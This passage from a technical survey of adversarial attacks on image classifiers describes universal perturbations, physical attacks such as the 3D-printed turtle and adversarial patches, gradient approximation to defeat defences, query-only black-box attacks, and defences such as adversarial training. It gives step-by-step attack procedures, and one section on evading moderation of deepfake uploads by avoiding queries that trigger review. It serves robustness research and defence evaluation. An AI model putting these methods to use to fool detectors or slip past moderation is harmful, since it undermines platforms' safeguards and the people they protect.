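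The attack was untargeted, but most of the perturbed images ended up with one of a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space. They also trained VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations added. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, and repeating the procedure did not help further.

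### Why one direction can work for many images

DeepFool's smallest perturbation for an image points straight at the nearest decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these directions for many images and found that a relatively small set of shared directions accounted for most of them. They then tested perturbations on CaffeNet with an ℓ2 norm about 4% of a typical image's. A random perturbation changed 10% of labels, one drawn at random from the 100 most important shared directions changed nearly 38%, and the one their algorithm computed changed 85%.

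If a flat boundary separates two equally common classes, moving every image the same way pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it. A single perturbation can then fool at most half the images, so shared directions alone can't explain how one perturbation fools more. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, argued that curvature explains the rest. If the boundary curves around an image like the side of a bowl, moving sideways in either direction soon reaches it. They proved that small universal perturbations exist when the boundary curves this way along the same directions for most images, and they found such directions in deep networks. This conflicts with the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

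*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes another explanation, based on features. Universal perturbations aimed at the label "sea lion" contain shapes recognisable as sea lions. When the network receives an image plus such a perturbation, its output depends mostly on the perturbation, and the image acts more like noise. The attack has also improved. The best fooling rate the survey lists for VGG-16 is 97.4%, and a method that uses none of the original training images reaches 89.5%.

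### Photographing printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop each picture automatically. They then classified the results with Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks to the printer or camera.

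The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that Inception v3 still misclassified in the photographs. Each setting used 102 images. For the last column, the team picked images that the network got right when clean and got wrong with at least 80% confidence when perturbed.

| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, picked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 53.3 | 66.7 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
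| Basic iterative | 47.6 | 47.9 | 59.6 | 40.0 |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 9.7 | 13.7 | 27.8 | 12.5 |

The single-step attack survived best, although the iterative attacks are stronger on the original files. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks use subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier to destroy. The last column supports this. Picking images with confident mistakes helped the single-step attack but made both iterative attacks less likely to survive, so high confidence on the digital file is a poor predictor of whether an attack will survive in a photograph.

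Photography itself may have caused some of the surviving mistakes, since it also made clean images harder to classify, so it helps to compare photographs of clean and perturbed images. For the single-step attack at ε = 16, the network's accuracy was 79.8% on the clean photographs and 36.4% on the perturbed ones. For the least-likely-class attack at ε = 4, the figures were 76.8% and 75.8%, so almost none of the attack's effect remained. All the photographs were taken indoors with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page, so the results may not hold at other angles.

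The team also tried simpler changes on the computer. Altering brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the single-step and basic iterative examples at ε = 16. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

### JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform shade to fine ripples. It divides the amount of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 10, an amount of 37 becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4 and is decoded as 40. An amount of 3 rounds to 0 and disappears. JPEG generally uses larger steps for finer patterns, so it tends to remove the faint, fine detail that makes up many perturbations.

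In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) compressed fast-gradient-sign examples at quality 75 out of 100 before giving them to OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with 58% accuracy on clean images.

| ε (out of 255) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression reversed much of the damage from the smallest perturbation but did far less against the larger ones. To test whether any disturbance of the same size would help, the researchers took the changes JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy at ε = 1 fell to 7%, so the benefit came from the way JPEG changes an image. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit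 mainly to the loss of fine detail.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG with four other ways of cleaning an image:

- averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops
- storing each colour value with only 3 bits
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds a smooth image from them
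- quilting, which rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean photographs

In the first test, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified attacked images after they had been cleaned. It labelled 40% to 60% of them correctly after cropping, and 30% to 40% after total variance minimisation or quilting. Its accuracy on clean images was 76%. Training networks on cleaned images helped considerably, as long as the attacker designed the attack against the original network. When the attacker had the retrained network's weights, JPEG and the 3-bit method were weak, but with cropping, total variance minimisation or quilting the network still labelled up to about half of the images correctly.

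Guo and colleagues concluded that a good defence should be random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker cannot easily include it in the gradient calculation. But the attackers in these tests never tried to do so.

### Averaging over transformations

An attacker who expects the image to change on its way to the classifier can plan for this. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation for this purpose. The attacker chooses a range of likely transformations T, such as rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise, and looks for an image x′ that gets the target label t on average over all of them:

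maximise E_T[log p(t | T(x′))] − λ·E_T[d(T(x′), T(x))]

Here p(t | T(x′)) is the probability that the network assigns to the target label t after the transformation T, and E_T is the average over random choices of T. The second term keeps the attacked image close to the original. It measures the distance d after the transformation because the classifier receives the transformed image. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

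The logarithm penalizes failures heavily. A transformation that leaves the target with a probability of 0.99 contributes −0.01 to the average, while one that leaves it with 0.01 contributes −4.6. The search therefore gains most by raising the target's probability under the transformations where the attack fails.

No one can compute the average over every possible rotation and lighting condition, but the attacker can estimate its gradient from a sample. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the same holds for an average as long as the choice of T does not depend on x′:

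∇E_T[log p(t | T(x′))] = E_T[∇log p(t | T(x′))] ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ ∇log p(t | Tᵢ(x′))

At every step, the attacker draws m random transformations, backpropagates through the network and each transformation to the original pixels, and averages the resulting gradients. Dong and colleagues' 2019 attack applies the same principle to a fixed set of image shifts.

Athalye and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels. The transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes in brightness. Inception v3 gave the target label to an average of 96.4% of 1,000 new random transformations of each attacked image.

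### The 3D-printed turtle

A solid object is harder to attack because its appearance changes with the viewing angle. Athalye and colleagues changed only the object's texture, the colour pattern on its surface. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so it is easy to compute how the pixel changes with the texture. Each step of the attack used a batch of 40 poses, at least 8 of them new. Across 200 simulated attacks on ten objects, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of new poses on average, though the rate varied widely between attacks.

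They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, with "rifle" and "espresso" as the respective target classes. For these objects, they added variations in lighting and the printer's colours to the range of transformations. They took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

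Inception v3 classified unperturbed prints of the turtle and the baseball correctly every time. Many of the wrong labels other than the target were close to it, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The experiment covered only two objects and one classifier, whose weights the attackers had, but it showed that an attack can work from more than one camera angle.

### Why robustness needs a larger perturbation

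A perturbation that works under several transformations must work under each one, so it must be at least as large as the smallest perturbation that works under any single transformation. It usually has to be larger, because the transformations require conflicting changes.

Suppose a classifier's score is the first pixel minus the second, x₁ − x₂, and the attacker needs to lower it by 0.2. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 and raising x₂ by 0.1 is enough. Now suppose the image may also arrive shifted by one pixel, which makes the score x₂ − x₃. Raising x₂ lowers the original score but raises the shifted one by the same amount, so the average gradient for x₂ is zero and the attacker leaves it unchanged. To lower both scores by 0.2, the attacker has to lower x₁ by 0.2 and raise x₃ by 0.2, which doubles the perturbation in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

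Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation could be smaller if it only had to survive rotation, rather than rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In their experiments, the average distance per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat photographs, although the two sets of images also differed in other ways. Some ranges of transformations are too wide for any attack. For example, no perturbation survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

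A perturbation also has to be robust to the specific changes it will undergo. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, which work across many images, were not automatically robust to transformations.

### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. Their attack replaces a small part of the picture with a patch that can contain any colours, and leaves the rest alone. They optimised the patch q over random images x, locations l and transformations T:

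maximise E[log p(t | A(q, x, l, T))]

The function A transforms the patch and pastes it into the image at location l. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, and averaging over locations and transformations lets the attacker put it almost anywhere. Researchers had earlier fooled face-recognition software with printed spectacle frames, but they designed each pair for one wearer and a fixed orientation.

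In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers placed a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had trained this patch on five networks, including VGG-16. They also trained patches on four of the networks and tested them on the fifth. These patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, but they had to be fairly large to fool a network they weren't trained on reliably. The printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

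Brown and colleagues think the attack works because the network must give each picture a single label. The network therefore has to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. People can see the patch but may take it for a sticker or a piece of art. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effect.

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes later work on smaller patches and patches that look like QR codes. Researchers have also used universal patches against detectors of synthetic images.

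### Transformations without a usable gradient

Expectation over transformation requires a slope for every transformation, and JPEG has no useful slope because it rounds. In the earlier example, rounding to the nearest 10 turned 37 into 40, and it would do the same to 38. The slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive stages, so this one stage makes the whole input gradient zero. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel.

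Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this by treating the two directions of the calculation differently. The attacker runs the real compression g on the way forward, so the loss is exact. On the way back, the attacker treats the compressed image as if it were the original, which amounts to giving g a slope of 1:

∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z L(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

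This works because a compressed image is very similar to the original, so brightening a pixel before compression usually brightens it afterwards. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. For a transformation that changes the image more, the attacker can use the slopes of a smooth function that imitates it. In their tests, the attack became much weaker, or useless, when the imitation also replaced the real transformation in computing the classifier's output.

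They used this approximation against JPEG and the 3-bit method, used expectation over transformation against random cropping, and combined the two against total variance minimisation and quilting. These attacks reduced even the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences to 0% accuracy, with a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm was only 1% of the image's.

An attacker may not know which compression setting the target uses. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that an example made for JPEG quality 50 fails at quality 75. The attacker can keep the perturbation to coarse patterns that JPEG preserves, though this sometimes weakens the attack. The attacker can also average over several settings, as *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) does with qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. Video codecs raise the same problem, with further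 changes between frames.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues applied the approximation to a real printer and camera in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). At each step they printed the current images, photographed the page, computed the gradient at the cropped photographs and used it to update the digital files. They tested six images on ResNet-50, which classified five of the clean originals correctly. After an attack with ordinary projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255, ResNet-50 classified none of the digital images correctly, but it classified three correctly once they were printed. After an attack that used the approximation, it classified none of the printed images correctly.

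The sample is tiny, but the perturbation is much smaller than those that survived best in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the attackers only had to fool the network through one printer and one phone, in photographs taken from nearly the same position, whereas the turtle had to fool it from many angles and in different lighting.

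## 2017 to 2020: attacks that only send queries

The attacks described so far compute gradients on the target model or on a surrogate. An attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs has to estimate a gradient or search without one. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers cut the number of queries needed to fool an ImageNet classifier from hundreds of thousands to fewer than a hundred in the easiest setting.

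### Measuring one pixel value at a time

Suppose the target returns a probability for every class. The attacker computes a loss f(x) from these and measures its slope at one pixel value by raising that value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the results:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else, and h is a small number. This finite difference takes two queries for each value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. Ten steps of the basic iterative method would take about three million.

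In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with gradients estimated from queries. ZOO stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its gradients. The Carlini and Wagner attack compares logits, which the target doesn't return, so ZOO compares the logarithms of the softmax probabilities instead. The difference between two of these logarithms equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

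The 2017 ZOO attack avoids estimating the full gradient at each step. It estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updates those values immediately. It also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges to the size of the image. For a 299 × 299 input to Inception v3, this reduces the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072.

The untargeted attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs with at most 384,000 queries each, fewer than it would have taken to estimate one full gradient. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box version. Chen and colleagues tried to force a chosen label on only one photograph, a bagel that they wanted the network to classify as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, and only when they refined the coarse grid in stages.

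### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every pixel value at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient of an average loss over noisy copies of the image:

J(x) = E[f(x + σu)]

The list u contains one random number per pixel value, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. σ sets the strength of the noise. When σ is small, J has nearly the same gradient as f.

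A noisy copy θ = x + σu has a probability density π(θ) proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖²/2σ²), and J(x) is the integral of f(θ)π(θ) over all θ. Only π depends on x, since f(θ) is the loss at a fixed point. The gradient of π with respect to x is π(θ)(θ − x)/σ², and θ − x is σu, so:

∇J(x) = ∫ f(θ) π(θ) (θ − x)/σ² dθ = (1/σ) E[f(x + σu)·u]

The last expression contains no slope of f. The attacker can estimate it by sending noisy copies, multiplying each noise pattern by the loss that comes back, and averaging. Ilyas and colleagues used every pattern twice, with opposite signs. With m pairs, the estimate is:

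ĝ = (1/2mσ) Σₖ [f(x + σuₖ) − f(x − σuₖ)]·uₖ

Subtracting the two losses cancels f(x) and the effect of curvature, which is the same in both directions. The two-pixel classifier with the score 2.4x₁ + 0.7x₂ − 1.3 shows why this matters. Its score at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25. The example uses σ = 0.01 and the random patterns (0.5, −1) and (1.2, 0.3).

| Pattern u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Contribution |
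|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | 0.2550 | 0.2450 | 0.5 × u = (0.25, −0.50) |
| (1.2, 0.3) | 0.2809 | 0.2191 | 3.09 × u = (3.71, 0.93) |

The average is (1.98, 0.21), and the true gradient is (2.4, 0.7). Both signs are right, and a sign step uses only the signs. Without the opposite copies, the estimate would be (23.2, −8.5), because the constant 0.25 divided by σ outweighs the differences.

Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in projected gradient descent, with 50 noisy copies per step. They attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels and a budget of ε = 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 231 steps.

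### Why a poor estimate is good enough

Fifty queries give a very poor estimate of 150,528 slopes. Suppose the loss is linear and all its slopes are the same size. Finite differences would give 25 slopes exactly, and moving those 25 values by ε would achieve 0.017% of the effect of a full sign step. With 25 Gaussian pairs, the estimated sign at each value is right only about 50.5% of the time, but the attacker can move all 150,528 values. The small surplus of correct signs achieves about 1% of the full effect, some 60 times as much as finite differences.

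This advantage depends on the ℓ∞ budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the two methods would do about equally well in this example.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurately an attack has to estimate the gradient's signs. They took a single sign step with ε = 0.05, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. The step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

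They also proved that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice, an attacker can assume that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and that the gradient changes little between steps of the attack (successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9). Their attack, Bandits, uses both patterns by estimating gradients for whole tiles of pixels and carrying earlier estimates forward to later steps. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES.

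### Random search

An attacker can also try changes without using the gradient and keep the ones that help. SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), picks a direction from a fixed set, such as single pixel values or wave patterns, and tries a small step each way along it.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made much larger changes:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by ε at random.
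2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose at random whether the whole square should be ε above or ε below the original image.
3. Send the result to the target. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong one, and undo it otherwise.
4. Return to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes.

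On a 224 × 224 image with 10,000 queries available, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image. A filter's output can change most when every pixel under it changes. If the filter is 3 × 3 and the attack changes 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square completely covers 16 filter positions, a 3 × 12 strip covers 10, and scattered pixels usually cover none.

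Tests on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 support this explanation. Changing scattered pixels with random signs took 401 queries on average. Changing squares with random signs within each square took 153, and changing squares with one sign per colour channel took 73. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the initial stripes alone often fooled the model.

A budget of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the changes are visible. With a budget of 4/255, the average on ResNet-50 rose to 652 queries.

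Random search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Projected gradient descent with 100 random starts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%. One run of the Square Attack's ℓ2 version reduced it to 2.4% without access to the weights.

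### Walking along the boundary

When the target returns only a label, finite differences usually come out as zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore worked backwards. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be random noise, and for a targeted one it is any image with the target label. Each step works as follows:

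1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance from the original image the same.
2. Move slightly towards the original.
3. Ask the target for the label. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and go back otherwise.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attack shortens them.

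On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found smaller ℓ2 changes than the Carlini and Wagner attack and slightly larger ones than DeepFool. It needed 1.2 million queries per image to converge, but far fewer to reach a barely noticeable change. Defensive distillation gave little protection on MNIST, where the typical squared distance rose by only about 17%. On CIFAR-10 that squared distance more than doubled, so distillation helped somewhat.

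Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. They found adversarial examples for both, but most needed much larger changes than those for ImageNet networks, and some had visible noise.

In a different label-only method, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and used the share of noisy copies that kept the target label as a substitute score. Each score takes dozens of queries, and each gradient estimate takes dozens of scores. The median attack took 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as when the classifier's real scores were available.

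### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, although a failed step also carries information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer:

1. Search along the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
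2. Send B copies of this image, each moved a small distance r in a random direction u_b. Record φ_b = +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if the correct label has returned.
3. Estimate the gradient direction as (1/B) Σ φ_b·u_b.
4. Step in that direction, away from the boundary, halving the step if it loses the wrong label. Return to step 1.

The estimate has the same form as NES, with +1 or −1 in place of the loss. It works only close to the boundary, where the copies fall on both sides. Further away, every copy would return +1 and the average would point in a random direction. When the split is uneven, subtracting the average value from each φ_b reduces the noise.

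Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. After 1,000 queries, its untargeted changes had a median ℓ∞ norm of 0.057, compared with 0.262 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.007 and 0.030. The Boundary Attack was designed to minimise ℓ2, but its changes were larger by that norm too, at 2.71 compared with 0.84 after 20,000 queries.

Later attacks need even fewer queries. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) reduced the number for ℓ∞ budgets. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance from the original image. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker can tell this without locating the exact boundary in either.

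### How many queries each attack needs

The table covers ImageNet attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. ZOO limits the ℓ2 norm instead, so it has no comparable figure.

| Goal | Attack | Target returns | Network | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | NES | Scores | Inception v3 | Mean 1,735 | 77.8% |
| Any wrong label | Bandits | Scores | Inception v3 | Mean 957 | 96.6% |
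| Any wrong label | Square Attack | Scores | Inception v3 | Mean 197, median 24 | 99.7% |
| Any wrong label | Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-50 | Mean 73, median 11 | 100% |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 50% |
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | Label | ResNet-50 | 5,000 to 20,000 | 50% |
| Chosen label | NES | Scores | Inception v3 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
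| Chosen label | Square Attack | Scores | Inception v3 | Median 2,859 | 100% |
| Chosen label | NES with substitute scores | Label | Inception v3 | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Chosen label | HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | More than 20,000 | 50% |

The figures for HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack are the numbers of queries at which the median perturbation falls within the budget. The means include only attacks that succeeded within 10,000 queries, so an attack that fails on difficult images gets a lower mean. The Bandits figure comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who corrected an error in the published Bandits code and reran it. The original Bandits paper reported a mean of 1,117.

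The number of queries depends as much on the attacker's goal as on the choice of attack. On Inception v3, the Square Attack's median query count is more than 100 times higher when the attacker wants a specific wrong label than when any wrong label is enough.

### Prices, rate limits and hidden scores

A service can limit or charge for queries. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, and in 2019 Google's image service accepted up to 1,800 requests a minute. One finite-difference gradient for a 224 × 224 image would take nearly three hours at Google's limit or cost over $700 at Clarifai's price. The Square Attack's 2,859 queries would take under two minutes or cost less than a dollar. Such restrictions mainly stop attacks that need many queries, though an attacker may have to repeat the queries for every frame of a video.

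Rounding the scores is a better obstacle to attacks that rely on tiny changes. ZOO used h = 0.0001, so a slope of 2.4 changes the loss by only about 0.0005 between the two queries. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, both answers will usually be identical. The attacker can respond by making larger changes, as the Square Attack does, or by using only the label.

Attacks can also work when the classifier hides most of its scores. Using only the top label and its probability, Ilyas and colleagues reached the target label on 93.6% of ImageNet images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They then attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying list of labels with scores that were not probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they gradually blended in a photograph of skiers while keeping "dog" on the list. The final image looked like the skiers, but the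 service's top label was "dog". This was a single demonstration with a budget of 0.1, twice the one in the table.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only attacks and harder to defend against.

### Watching for near-duplicate queries

Query attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and flagging any new query whose average distance to the nearest stored ones falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the service would flag 0.1% of the images in a random stream of training images.

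*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this defence for working only with small datasets and for resetting its records after each detection, which let a persistent attacker continue from other accounts. Blacklight offered a more scalable detector, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attackers who adapted their queries to it usually succeeded.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that similarity checks may also raise false alarms on harmless series of images, such as stills from a security camera. Successive frames sent to a deepfake detector would look just as suspicious. A defender could instead flag accounts that send many images close to the decision boundary, but by the time an account has sent that many, the attacker may be close to success.

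### Saving queries with a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate can start from a transferred adversarial example. One query shows whether it already works, and if it doesn't, the attacker can improve it with more queries. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) introduced two versions of SimBA that use a surrogate. The first tests pixel values more often where the surrogate's gradient is large. The second also alternates between transfer steps and queries, which helps when either method alone gets stuck. This raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries.

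*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses surrogates or image-generating models to reduce the number of queries. Query counts don't include the work of training the surrogate.

### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) observed that an untargeted attack can waste queries by drifting between wrong labels. Their method makes the attack target whichever wrong label is leading early on. On ResNet-50, this cut the average number of iterations by up to 43%. It helped SimBA and a cross-entropy version of the Square Attack, but not Bandits or attacks that already compare the correct label with the leading wrong one, such as the original untargeted Square Attack. A deepfake detector with two labels has only one wrong label, so an attack on it can't drift between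 wrong labels.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) places a few rectangles over 1% to 2% of the image and adjusts them using the scores the model returns. It reports high success with few queries, but the change is visible.

Counting queries also gives every answer equal weight. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that on a moderated platform, some answers can trigger a human review or a penalty. For someone uploading deepfakes to a platform that suspends accounts, a few "fake" verdicts could do more harm than thousands of "real" ones. The paper's label-only attack therefore makes more queries with safe answers in order to get fewer answers that trigger a response. When searching for the boundary, it tests points closer to the safe side instead of always halving the interval, and it takes more of its random samples from that side.

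## 2017 to 2026: defences, and how attacks are used to test them

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers, but the defences have often proved much weaker in later tests than first reported. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that turned out to be ineffective.

The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. A high figure may only mean that the attack was weak, and the people who report it usually built the defence and chose the attack themselves. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

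### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and E is the average over the training images. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and attack each one with projected gradient descent, using the network's current weights.
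2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Update the weights, and repeat with the next batch.

Step 2 doesn't account for how the best attack changes when the weights change. By Danskin's theorem, this is valid if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

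Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained on single-step examples with a large ε learned to recognise that narrow set and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent sometimes gave every image the same label. For CIFAR-10, the team made the network's layers ten times wider.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
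|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, transfer attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial training, strongest white-box attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.9 percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training with a ten-step attack also takes nine times as much computation per training step.

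A network trained against one kind of perturbation may not resist another. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, also kept good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5. But the Square Attack later succeeded with smaller ℓ2 perturbations, which showed that projected gradient descent had missed many of the adversarial examples.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

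Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design spoils the gradient an attacker would follow.

A shattered gradient comes from an operation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect. Athalye and colleagues got around this as they did for JPEG, by replacing the encoding with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 50% the encoding's developers had measured to 0%.

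Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training gave much less protection than adversarial training alone. The new attack reduced the combined defence's accuracy from a reported 80% to 30%. The developers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized and padded each image at random, an operation that attackers also use to improve transfer. Its developers tested it with an attack on a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on all the patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation needs only a sample of the patterns at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

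Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs an image through a long chain of calculations. If each of 100 stages has a slope of 0.5, the slopes multiply to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and if each has a slope of 1.5, they multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both had this problem because they use an image-generating model to move each input towards a more typical image before classifying it.

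Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only among images that the cleaning step g would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and optimises z, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through g. This works in theory against Defense-GAN, but in practice its cleaning step was imperfect and altered the images anyway. A second attack, which approximated the gradient in the same way as for JPEG compression, succeeded on 45% of images. The same approximation was enough to defeat PixelDefend.

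| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
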